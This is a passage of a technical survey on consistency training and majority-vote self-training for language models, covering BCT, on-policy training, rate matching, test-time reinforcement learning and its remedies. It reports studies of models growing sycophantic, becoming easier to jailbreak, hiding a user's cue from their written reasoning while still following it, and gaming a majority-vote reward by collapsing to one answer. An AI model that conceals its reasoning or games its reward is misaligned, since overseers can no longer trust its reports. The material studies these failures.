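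Training for one kind of consistency could also damage another. After Gemma 3 27B was trained with BCT to respond calmly to repeated rejection, the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded rose from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

BCT's results also depend on how researchers apply it. In the same experiments, Gautam's group used BCT on jailbreak data, and the jailbreak success rate on Gemma 3 27B stayed almost unchanged at 51%. Irpan's group had used BCT to lower the rate from 76% to 11% on the same model and a test set of the same name. The two groups built their training data differently, and Gautam's group trained only weights that it had added to the model.

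### Learning from the student's own responses

In BCT, the student learns to continue text written by the teacher. If the student begins its answer to the cued prompt by saying that 17 × 6 is a little under 100, no training example covers how to continue from there. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the student on responses generated by its current version, which is called *on-policy* training.

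The student writes a response $y$ to the cued prompt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the initial model, reads the same response after the clean prompt and gives a probability for each token without writing anything itself. Training then lowers

$$\delta_t=\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,y_{<t},x_{\text{cued}})-\ln\pi_T(y_t\,|\,y_{<t},x_{\text{clean}})$$

on average, where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. Averaged over the student's responses, this is a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher.

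Suppose the student answers with a single letter. Because of the user's suggestion, it gives B a probability of 0.40, and it writes B. The teacher, whose prompt omits the suggestion, gives B only 0.02. Then $\delta_t=\ln(0.40/0.02)\approx 3.0$, and training makes B less probable. If the student instead writes A, to which it gives 0.58 and the teacher gives 0.97, $\delta_t$ is about −0.5 and training makes A more probable. The student gets this correction at every token, including tokens that follow its own mistakes.

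Han and colleagues used three models from different families and drew the test questions from the same 57 subjects as the training questions. Before training, the models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on stored responses lowered this to 11.2%, and on-policy training lowered it to 8.1%. Some of the remaining cases must be ordinary errors, because this measure includes wrong answers the models would have given anyway.

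On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. In one case, fine-tuning on stored responses lowered a model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points, a drop that on-policy training largely avoided. On-policy training also kept the defense rate against jailbreaks near 99%, even with an attacker trained separately against each model. The paper's abstract and introduction give different defense rates for fine-tuning on stored responses, so the size of on-policy training's advantage on jailbreaks is unclear.

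The teacher is still the initial model given the clean prompt. Han and colleagues changed which responses the student learns from, but if the teacher is confident in a wrong answer, such as 17 × 6 = 112, the student moves toward that answer too.

### Matching how often, and leaving the rest free

A clean prompt contains no suggestion from the user, so the response to it doesn't mention one. BCT trains the model to give the same response to the cued prompt, which does contain a suggestion. This penalizes mentioning the suggestion as well as being influenced by it, so a model could learn to stop mentioning the suggestion and still follow it.

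Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that responses mentioned the cue substantially less often after BCT, both for the trained cue and on average for five others. They looked only at questions where the cue had switched the model's answer to the wrong option. Chua's group had seen a hint of the same thing in GPT-3.5. Among the responses they read that followed a user's suggestion, 4% of 84 mentioned the suggestion before BCT and none of 42 did afterwards, but these samples are too small to show a change.

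This matters to anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check why it gave an answer. If the reasoning includes "you suggested B, so I'll go with B", the model is being sycophantic, but the reader can see that it is.

Imran and colleagues therefore matched only the rate of a chosen behavior, such as picking the answer the user suggested. They sample many responses to each prompt and let $T=1$ if a response shows the behavior and $T=0$ if it doesn't. With $p$ as the rate on the cued prompt and $p_{\text{ref}}$ as the rate on the clean one, each response to the cued prompt gets the reward

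$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

Suppose the model picks B in 40% of responses when the user suggests it and in 5% otherwise. A response that picks B gets a reward of $-(0.35)(0.60)=-0.21$, and one that picks another answer gets $-(0.35)(-0.40)=+0.14$. Reinforcement learning then makes B less common. As the rates approach each other, the rewards shrink to zero. If the model comes to pick B less often than it does on the clean prompt, the signs reverse. A response that picks A gets the same reward whether or not it mentions the user's suggestion.

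The experiments used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B. Imran and colleagues trained them on one cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on very hard questions with six cues. On the trained cue, BCT reduced switching toward the wrong answer more than rate matching did. On the untrained cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching reduced average switching with GPT OSS. Rate matching did not significantly lower how often the models mentioned any of the untrained cues, but it did lower how often GPT OSS mentioned the trained one. The reward therefore does not rule out the problem.

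Rate matching needed far fewer questions than BCT but far more computation. For each of 64 questions, it used 128 responses to each of two prompts, or 16,384 responses in all. BCT used one stored response for each of 2,048 questions, which was about the number it had needed in preliminary runs to have a significant effect.

The method also doesn't require a clean prompt. A researcher could ask the same question with its options in several orders and pull the rate for each order toward their average. However, the researcher then has to choose the reference, and that reference can drift. The clean rate can drift because it comes from the model being trained, and these experiments did not use an optional extra reward that would hold it in place. A penalty for moving too far from a fixed copy of the model limits the drift.

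## Majority votes as training labels, 2022–2026

Random sampling gives language models a built-in perturbation. A model that answers the same question 20 times may use different reasoning and reach several answers. Researchers have used the most common of these answers as a pseudo-label and trained the model to give it more often.

### From voting to training

Voting began as a way to get better answers from a trained model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled several chains of reasoning for each question and kept the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of four language models on arithmetic and commonsense questions, and 5 or 10 samples gave most of the gain. The paper also suggested fine-tuning a model on its voted answers so that it would need only one response per question.

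In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang and colleagues had a language model answer each unlabeled question many times, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the most common answer. This is classic self-training, with the labels chosen by majority vote before training starts.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used reinforcement learning instead, so the labels change as the model does. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. One update goes like this:

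1. Sample $N$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to a question.
2. Extract the final answers and find the most common one, $y^*$.
3. Give each response a reward of 1 if its answer is $y^*$, and 0 otherwise.
4. Change the weights to make the rewarded responses more probable. The changed model then casts the next round of votes.

Several later studies use a training rule called GRPO, which compares each reward $r_i$ with the others for the same question:

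$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. Suppose a model answers 17 × 6 eight times, getting 102 five times and 96 three times. Each response with 102 has an advantage of +0.77, and each with 96 has −1.29. If 96 had won by five votes to three, each response with 96 would have had the advantage of +0.77. If all eight responses agree, every advantage is zero, and the question has no effect on the update.

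### Gains from voting

Zuo and colleagues reported that a model can become more accurate than the majority votes it learned from, and nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true answers.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, testing the method on five small open models and six sets of questions. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and MATH500 contains 500 competition problems. GPQA has multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science, and the MMLU-Pro questions used here are multiple-choice mathematics. Each cell gives the share of sampled responses that were correct before and after training. The "after" figures come from the final version of each model, so a late collapse lowers them.

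| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.9 → 3.3 | 0.8 → collapse | 22.0 → 33.6 | 50.7 → 62.3 | 24.1 → 23.5 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.9 → 16.7 | 2.4 → 3.3 | 34.3 → 44.8 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 29.6 → 28.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.2 → 20.0 | 6.1 → 17.4 | 43.1 → 52.7 | 74.0 → 79.5 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 11.1 → 19.1 | 8.0 → 15.2 | 46.8 → 53.7 | 73.2 → 77.9 | 25.8 → 28.4 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
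| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.4 → 13.3 | 0.3 → collapse | 18.5 → 29.9 | 40.3 → 57.4 | 26.4 → 27.9 | 43.5 → collapse |

Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 runs, often by 5 to 17 points. The AIME results are less certain than the others because each AIME set has only 30 problems.

Training on majority votes can teach a model to give in one response the answer that would have won a vote, which explains much of the gain. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and a single wrong answer has 0.4, one response is right 60% of the time, but a vote among 15 responses is right 79% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested this on MATH500 by tracking the problems that a vote before training got right. By the end of training, Llama solved about 90% of them, and the mathematics version of Qwen solved nearly all. Both also solved some problems that the initial vote had missed, perhaps because reasoning learned on one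 problem helped with similar ones.

The right answer can win most large votes with a probability below one half, for example when its probability is 0.35 and three wrong answers have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20.

Even a wrong label can give many responses the correct reward. Suppose that among 20 responses, one wrong answer appears three times, the right answer appears twice, and 15 other wrong answers appear once each. Majority voting rewards the three responses that share a wrong answer and not the two right ones, but it gives the other 15 a reward of 0, as the true label would.

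The method's reliance on scattered errors may also explain where it failed in Wang's table. Five of the seven failures were on the two multiple-choice tests, where there are only a few wrong options, so wrong answers can more easily form a majority. The other two were on AIME 2025, with models that initially got less than 1% of answers right.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of training on true answers could be obtained by training on majority votes instead. They trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on nine other sets of mathematics, coding and general questions. The table gives average scores.

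| Model | Before | Majority votes | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24.0 | 32.6 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.0 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.5 | 41.4 | 43.9 |

Training on majority votes gave 75% to 83% of the improvement that training on true answers gave. Part of both improvements may come from learning to write answers in the expected format. The smallest model's score on one coding test roughly tripled, for instance, although all the training problems were mathematical. The comparison also favors majority voting, because Ye and colleagues used labeled validation problems to pick the best version from any run that later collapsed, and someone without labels would not know when to stop training.

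### More votes for the wrong answer

If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, the wrong answer wins 65% of 3-vote polls, 68% of 5-vote polls, 79% of 15-vote polls and about 98% of 101-vote polls. On this question, voting is therefore more likely to produce a wrong label than taking a single response, and each extra pair of votes raises that risk.

Wang and colleagues proved a general version for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer with probability $\rho$, the chance that a poll of $m$ votes goes against the model's usual answer is at most

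$$\exp\big(-2m(\rho-\tfrac12)^2\big)$$

For $\rho=0.4$ and 200 votes, this is 2%. With enough votes, the label therefore almost always matches the model's usual answer, right or wrong. If the usual answer is wrong on a fifth of the questions, about a fifth of the labels will be wrong even with many votes. Wang and colleagues note that these questions generally can't be identified without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one.

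More votes reduce random variation in the labels. When Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 responses per question on the AMC problems, more responses made both the labels and progress steadier. Ye and colleagues, however, saw no lasting benefit in accuracy. In a variant of their method, designed to avoid collapse, the average score was 34.4 with 8 responses, 34.7 with 16 and 34.4 with 64, although each step took five times as long with 64 as with 8.

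Voting also discards information about the losing answers. An answer that wins by five votes to three produces the same label as one that wins by seven to one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the discarded answers may include the right one, especially on complex problems.

These calculations describe one round of voting, but in test-time reinforcement learning the winning answer also becomes more probable in the next round. If a wrong answer's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7, its chance of winning a 15-vote majority rises from 79% to 95%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and gains votes each round, and tries to break it by checking answers with outside tools.

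### When every answer became "1"

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could also earn the full majority-vote reward by giving the same answer, such as "0", to every mathematics problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues found that training on majority votes raised accuracy at first, but with prolonged training the model learned to exploit the reward and its accuracy collapsed.

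Ye and colleagues recorded such a collapse in detail with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each update used 128 problems with eight responses each. During the collapse, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while the accuracy of the responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The maximum reward was apparently 2, with one point for agreement and one for the correct format. By the end, nearly every response gave the answer "1". This was the true answer to about 2.4% of the problems, which explains the remaining accuracy.

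A model trained on majority votes could still reason correctly but give the wrong answer. When asked for the sum of the two values of $x$ at which a fraction's denominator is zero, one such model correctly found $-\frac23$ and $-1$, added them to get $-\frac53$, and then gave its final answer as 1. During training, the probabilities of the answer tokens moved away from those of the original model much faster than the probabilities of the reasoning tokens did.

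Ye and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each possible answer $k$ has a score

$$\ell_k(x)=w_k^{\top}h(x)+b_k$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's internal state just before it answers question $x$. The term $b_k$ is the same for every question. If "1" wins a vote on one question, training raises $b_1$, which makes "1" more probable on all the others. Suppose "1" has a probability of 5% on an unrelated question. Adding 3 to $b_1$ while the other scores stay the same raises that probability to 51%, and "1" may start winning votes there as well.

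Two features of the training rule contribute to the collapse. First, GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, summed over tokens. Changing the final answer affects only a few tokens, while changing the reasoning affects hundreds, so increasing agreement by changing the answer incurs a smaller penalty. Second, once all the responses agree, every advantage is zero and training does not push the model away from the shared answer. The proof shows that collapse is a stable end state under these assumptions, but not that every training run must reach it.

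Starting with a more accurate model delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for ten passes through the data. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8%, then fell to 75.1%.

### Agreement without correct answers

A model can also become fixed on a different wrong answer to each question. Wang and colleagues show this by training the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Only 0.8% of its responses were correct before training, so the most common answer was almost never right, and the accuracy of the pseudo-labels stayed close to zero throughout training. Agreement among the responses rose steadily toward 100%, while their accuracy eventually fell to zero. All four label-free methods that Wang and colleagues compared, including their own, collapsed with this model on these problems.

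Average accuracy can hide a milder version of this problem. Ye and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on majority votes for the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Before training, 6.9% of its responses were correct, and on 23.3% of the problems at least one of 16 responses was correct. Afterwards, both figures were 6.7%, because every response was correct on two problems and wrong on the other 28. The average had hardly changed, but voting or searching among the model's responses could no longer find a right answer to any of those 28.

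The same thing happened to a lesser degree where average accuracy improved. On the AMC problems, training Qwen2.5 7B on majority votes raised the share of correct responses from 22.4% to 40.7%, but the share of problems with at least one correct response out of eight fell from 63.9% to 55.4%. On the easier MATH500, both measures rose for this model.

### The starting model

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested majority votes as training labels for Qwen and Llama models, using 1,024 questions in either mathematics or science. They first used true answers to remove questions that a model got right in all or none of 16 attempts. Training on majority votes succeeded only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, and it did so in both subjects. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then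 collapsed after 500 steps as it moved toward a single answer.

This finding is less favorable than the results of Wang and colleagues, in which general Qwen models and Llama often improved on mathematics. But Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the questions they trained on, while Rahman and colleagues tested on other questions and emphasized the effects of prolonged training. Ye and colleagues also found a modest gain for Llama on new questions, but they used labeled problems to choose the best version of the model.

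Rahman and colleagues then tried to make Llama 3.2 3B a better starting point by continuing its original training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuning it on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. Training on majority votes then improved the model substantially. The gain was smaller when they skipped the extra mathematical text. When the fine-tuning examples contained only final solutions, majority votes did not help, even with the extra mathematical text. The standard instruction-tuned Llama did not improve or got worse.

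Their explanation is that the better-prepared models more often gave answers that followed from their reasoning, as judged by another language model. Rewarding an answer in such a model also rewards the reasoning that led to it. If a model's answers often don't follow from its reasoning, the reward can strengthen the answer alone. The preparation still depended on labels, because Rahman and colleagues had kept only fine-tuning examples with correct final answers.

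A related experiment suggests that the number of wrong labels matters less than whether the labels can change with the model. Rahman and colleagues replaced some true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and kept these labels fixed. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the questions had wrong labels. With majority votes, a model can change the labels by changing its answers. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the less any reward depends on independent evidence, the more easily shared errors and exploitation can affect it.

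### Compared with confirmation bias in classifiers

With enough samples, the majority answer is the one to which the model gives the highest probability, so majority voting follows the same rule that Lee used for pseudo-labels in 2013. Language models need a vote because many chains of reasoning can end in the same answer, and there are too many to add up their probabilities directly.

The feedback is therefore similar to the two-class case, in which a classifier became surer of a wrong "cat" label with every step. Vote share, like the confidence that FixMatch thresholds, can be high even when the label is wrong. On AIME 2025, a rule requiring nearly unanimous votes would have accepted more and more labels as training went on, almost all of them wrong. FixMatch also improved and then collapsed when its student trained on weakly altered images.

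Random sampling is a weak perturbation in a similar sense. It produces several solutions to the same question, but it does not connect that question to others that the model answers correctly. A mistake that appears in every solution is like the group of mislabeled hairless dogs with no links to the rest of their class.

Majority-vote training can also change a language model's final answer while leaving correct reasoning in place. An ordinary classifier can't fail this way because its pseudo-label trains the whole path from image to class, whereas a language model writes its reasoning separately from its answer.

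Recovery may also be harder. When a classifier is confidently wrong, a true label produces a large gradient toward the right class, but GRPO can only strengthen responses that the model samples. If the right answer has a probability of 1%, eight samples will all miss it 92% of the time. Even if the reward were then based on the true answer, all eight responses would score zero, so every advantage would be zero and the reward would not correct the mistake.

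## Earlier remedies tried on language models, 2025–2026

Researchers have tried versions of most of the semi-supervised remedies on language models, and several prevent or delay collapse. Correcting a confident mistake is harder, and the clearest success so far depends on evidence from outside the model.

### Checking votes with tools

Arazo and colleagues kept true labels in every batch. A model that trains on unlabeled mathematics problems has no true labels, but a computer can check some of its calculations. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses such checks to change the vote. A verifier, which is a second language model, reads the problem and one sampled response, then writes a short Python program that recalculates the answer. If the program's output matches the response's answer $a_i$, the response gets a weight $w_i$ of $\omega$ votes instead of one. The pseudo-label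 is the answer with the most weighted votes:

$$\tilde y^*=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]$$

Suppose five of eight responses to 17 × 6 give 96 and three give 102. An ordinary vote picks 96. If each response that passes the verifier counts as $\omega=5$ votes, and two of the correct responses pass, then 102 wins by 11 votes to 5. But if the verifier also wrongly passes two of the responses that give 96, then 96 wins by 13 to 11.

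Such errors are common. With the model that gained most on AIME, the verifier classified only about 73% of responses correctly. This may be why giving verified responses extra votes worked better than ignoring unverified ones. A weight of 2 for verified responses worked almost as well as a weight of 5.

The table gives the percentage of correct responses. Arrows run from training on ordinary majority votes to training on tool-checked votes.

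| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

Many of these gains are no larger than the spread between runs, and some of the majority-vote figures come from the original TTRL paper rather than a new run. Still, the tool checks did better in all 15 comparisons, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

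About half of the largest gain came from running the code. On AIME, the mathematics version of Qwen scored 15.8% with ordinary votes, 18.3% when the verifier judged responses without running code, and 20.8% when it ran code. The verifier could solve only 1.7% of the AIME problems itself, so it had little mathematical ability to transfer. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B did almost as well when they wrote the checking programs themselves.

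A verifier that is too weak makes the labels worse. A model with 0.5 billion weights scored 32.0% on MATH500 with a verifier of the same size and 34.6% with ordinary votes. The verifier often copied the response's answer into the program and printed it, so the check confirmed the answer whether or not it was correct.

Tool checks made the biggest difference on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The verifier translated each puzzle solution into formal constraints that a solver could test. A small Qwen model solved 52.1% of the puzzles before training, 48.6% after training on ordinary votes and 78.5% after training on checked votes. Even with a perfect checker, however, this method cannot supply a right answer that the model never samples.

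### Adding reference answers

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) mixed true answers into a different kind of label-free training. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 general-knowledge questions, then trained it on its own answers, one per question. They ran this loop for five rounds, with each newly trained model answering the same questions. They tested each model on 600 multiple-choice questions outside the training set.

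One version of self-training replaced half of each round's answers with the correct ones. Test accuracy was 57.3% before training, 56.7% after five rounds of ordinary self-training and 56.9% with the correct answers mixed in. The correct answers made no clear difference to accuracy on new questions. They may still have corrected mistakes on the training questions, which this test did not measure.

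### Caution about weak majorities

FixMatch leaves out unlabeled images when the network is unsure about them. Wang and colleagues' method keeps every question but changes the model less when the vote is close, because another sample of responses might give a different winner.

It trains on pairs of responses. In each pair, one response agrees with the majority answer and the other does not, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. Let $\nu_i$ be the current model's probability that pair $i$ is in the right order. Within each question $x$, the pair gets the weight

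$$w_i=\frac{\nu_i^{1/\beta_x}}{\sum_k\nu_k^{1/\beta_x}}$$

and contributes to the update in proportion to $w_i(1-\nu_i)$. A close vote gives the question a small $\beta_x$, which moves weight toward pairs that the model already ranks in the same order as the pseudo-label. These pairs need little further change.

Suppose a question has two pairs, with $\nu=0.8$ and $\nu=0.4$. At $\beta_x=1$, their weights are 0.67 and 0.33, and their contributions add up to 0.33. At $\beta_x=0.25$, the weights are 0.94 and 0.06, and the total falls to 0.22. The second pair, which the model ranks differently from the pseudo-label, now has little effect.

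This method matched or beat the best competing label-free method in 24 of 30 cases, across six question sets and five models. But it offers the least protection against a confident wrong majority, and it was one of the four methods that collapsed on AIME 2025.

Filtering by confidence can also make a model more overconfident. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the answers in each round, overconfidence grew more than with ordinary self-training, though they ran this test only once.

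### Teachers that change slowly

A mean teacher changes more slowly than its student. In test-time reinforcement learning, new votes among the model's answers set the labels after each update, so an error can affect the next labels almost immediately. Rahman and colleagues' experiment with fixed wrong labels suggests that labels are safer when they can't change with the model.

The original TTRL code keeps a frozen copy of the initial model, but the copy doesn't vote. Training only adds a small penalty, with a weight of 0.001, for moving away from it. Using a simplified model of training on one question, Hwang and Hwang (2026) estimate in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that a comparable penalty would have to be more than 300 times stronger to keep the answers spread out. The estimate is rough because it treats each answer as a single choice rather than a sequence of many tokens.

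Co-rewarding, a method from 2025, has one version that takes labels from a slowly updated copy of the model and another that takes votes across paraphrases of a question. Ye and colleagues tested the paraphrase version. It averaged 34.7 with Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 32.6 for ordinary majority voting, but scored slightly below majority voting with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. In a longer run, the model became increasingly uncertain instead of settling on one answer, and its accuracy fell. Paraphrasing therefore did not solve the problem, but this comparison does not show whether the slowly updated copy would.

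### Rewarding rare answers

An *exploration bonus* is an extra reward for responses with rare answers. Hwang and Hwang calculated how large it has to be to prevent collapse. If $N_a$ of the $G$ responses to a question give answer $a$, each of them gets a bonus of

$$-c\,\ln\frac{N_a}{G}$$

where $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose seven of eight responses say 96 and one says 102. The majority reward gives 1 to each response with 96 and 0 to the response with 102. With $c=0.5$, the bonus brings these totals to 1.07 and 1.04, so training still favors 96. With $c=0.6$, the totals are 1.08 and 1.25, so it favors the rare answer. The two totals are equal when

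$$c=\frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

which is 0.514 for groups of eight and 0.241 for groups of 64.

The required size also depends on whether the bonus is added before or after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the majority rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the division widens the gap between the two answers from 1 to about 3. A bonus added after the division has to overcome this wider gap, which raises the threshold for a nearly collapsed model from 0.514 to 1.554.

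In the simplified model, the threshold after the division is about 1.375 when the answers are still spread out. Below 1.375, the answers collapse whatever the starting point. Above 1.554, even collapsed answers spread out again. Between the two values, the answers stay as they started, whether spread out or collapsed, so it is easier to prevent collapse than to undo it.

Hwang and Hwang tested these thresholds by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH500 problems, which they chose using the true answers so that the initial majority answer was wrong on about half of them. They then measured the share of problems on which at least 95% of responses gave the same answer, excluding problems that were close to unanimous before training. After 200 steps, this share was 66% to 79% without a bonus. With $c=0.6$, it was at most 2% when the bonus was applied before the division and 62% to 77% when it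 was applied after. Runs at other values of $c$ put one threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 and the other between 1.2 and 1.8, in line with the predictions.

The next table shows how preventing collapse affected accuracy. For the last column, a separate model trained to score reasoning steps picked the best of 32 responses.

| Training | Single response correct | Right answer among 32 responses | Most common answer correct | Picked response correct |
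|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 81.6% | 53.7% | 60.3% |
| No bonus | 48.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| $c=0.6$, before the division | 36.5% | 71.0% | 51.8% | 56.9% |
| $c=0.6$, after the division | 48.7% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 52.8% |

The bonus preserved many right answers that ordinary majority-vote training lost. But it also removed almost all of the improvement in single responses, because that improvement comes from concentrating on the majority answer. The untrained model had the highest scores in the other three columns. Neither kind of training helped on these problems for someone who can generate 32 responses and choose well among them.

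A larger bonus did more damage. With $c=0.8$ before the division, single-response accuracy fell to 24.3% in two runs. In a third, nearly all responses reached the length limit, and few gave a final answer.

An exploration bonus doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. Hwang and Hwang proved that, in the simplified model, any term that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities. If the answer 96 starts at 50% probability and 102 at 30%, the bonus can narrow the gap but can't put 102 ahead. Real models share weights between questions, so the order can change, but the bonus doesn't make a change toward the right answer more likely.

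The bonus discourages unanimous answers to a question, much as a class-balance term discourages a classifier from giving every image the same label. The experiment doesn't show whether the bonus would prevent a model from collapsing to the same answer for almost every question in free-form mathematics, because that collapse did not occur in these runs. Even without the bonus, no single answer won the vote on more than nine of the 128 problems.

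### Masking the answer tokens

Ye and colleagues designed a remedy for the case where every answer becomes "1". They still use the final answers to calculate rewards, but set the gradient to zero on the answer tokens. If a model works out that 17 × 6 is 102 and that answer wins the vote, training strengthens the reasoning without directly making the final "102" more probable. The model can then no longer earn more reward just by learning to end every response with the same number.

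They made two other changes. First, they rewarded each response by the share of the group that gave the same answer, instead of giving 1 to responses with the most common answer and 0 to the rest. Suppose eight responses split 4–3–1 among three answers. After GRPO's normalization, the majority reward gives the most common answer an advantage of +1 and both others −1. With the new reward, the advantages are +0.77, −0.26 and −2.32, so training penalizes the second most common answer much less. If there are only two answers, both rewards give the same advantages after normalization.

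Second, the model reads pairs of its own solutions and writes only a short final answer for each pair. With eight responses, this adds 56 votes to the original eight. These comparisons took much less time than sampling 64 full responses and gave a slightly higher average score, 35.2 compared with 34.4.

The table adds the new method to the earlier comparison of majority votes and true answers, with average scores on the same nine sets of questions. The majority-vote scores again come from the best version of each model.

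| Model | Majority votes | Full method | Without masking | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.9 | 31.2 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 | 43.9 |

Masking added only 0.5 to 1.1 points to these scores, but it made training much more stable. The full method remained stable through ten passes over the training problems, while removing the mask brought the collapse back. When training doesn't collapse, researchers also have less need for labeled problems to decide when to stop it.

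A partial mask can be enough. Training stayed stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of their usual gradient from the vote, but accuracy slowly declined at half, and the model soon collapsed at three quarters.

Ye and colleagues also trained on the test questions, as in the original TTRL. They report an improvement of 4.24 points over majority voting, but this was the largest of three improvements and an average of two different measures. The table shows each measure separately, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. Each cell gives the figures before training, after training on majority votes, and after training with the full method.

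| Model | Single response correct | At least one response correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 27.3%, 38.0%, 41.5% | 49.6%, 47.3%, 52.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.6%, 33.2%, 34.2% | 46.3%, 37.0%, 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7%, 46.9%, 46.8% | 56.8%, 52.2%, 55.2% |

For the two larger models, the masking method's main benefit was keeping right answers among the samples. Unlike the exploration bonus, it did this without losing the gains in single responses, but the two studies used different problems, so their results can't be compared directly.

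Masking still depends on the vote. If most responses contain the same misreading of a problem, training strengthens that misreading, even though it excludes the answer tokens.

### Softer targets and calibration

Soft labels and mixup made image classifiers less overconfident and more accurate. Sumit and colleagues tested whether similar remedies would do the same for a language model that repeatedly trains on its own answers.

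They separated two properties of confidence. *Temperature* is how confident the model is overall, and dividing all its logits by one number can correct it without changing which answer comes first. *Discrimination* is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which this rescaling generally can't fix. They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 50%.

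Because the initial model was very overconfident, they first used labeled questions to find a temperature that matched its average confidence to its accuracy. The table shows the results after five rounds with that temperature fixed. The last column is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | Discrimination | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 71.1% | about 0 |
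| Ordinary self-training | 56.7% | 70.4% | +4.9 |
| One pass over the answers instead of two | 56.9% | 72.7% | −1.7 |
| No loss on tokens already above 90% | 56.8% | 71.4% | −1.9 |
| Reward for higher entropy | 56.5% | 71.5% | 0.0 |
| Focal loss | 56.5% | 74.2% | −13.2 |
| Two samples per question, no truncation | 56.3% | 74.2% | −6.9 |
| Half correct answers | 56.9% | 72.0% | −19.0 |

The focal loss gives less weight to answers the model already predicts confidently. The focal loss and using two samples per question improved discrimination but left the model underconfident. The other remedies mostly changed the temperature.

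None of the remedies made the model more accurate than it had been at the start. Ordinary self-training had lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points, though, so there was little lost knowledge to restore. Self-training had mainly made the model's confidence less reliable. Among the 20% of questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

The experiments also show why the model became more confident. Training on sampled answers, like training on BCT's stored responses, should not make a model more certain on average. If an answer has a probability of 0.7, a training step raises its logit by 0.3 in 70% of cases and lowers it by 0.7 in the other 30%, so the average change is zero.

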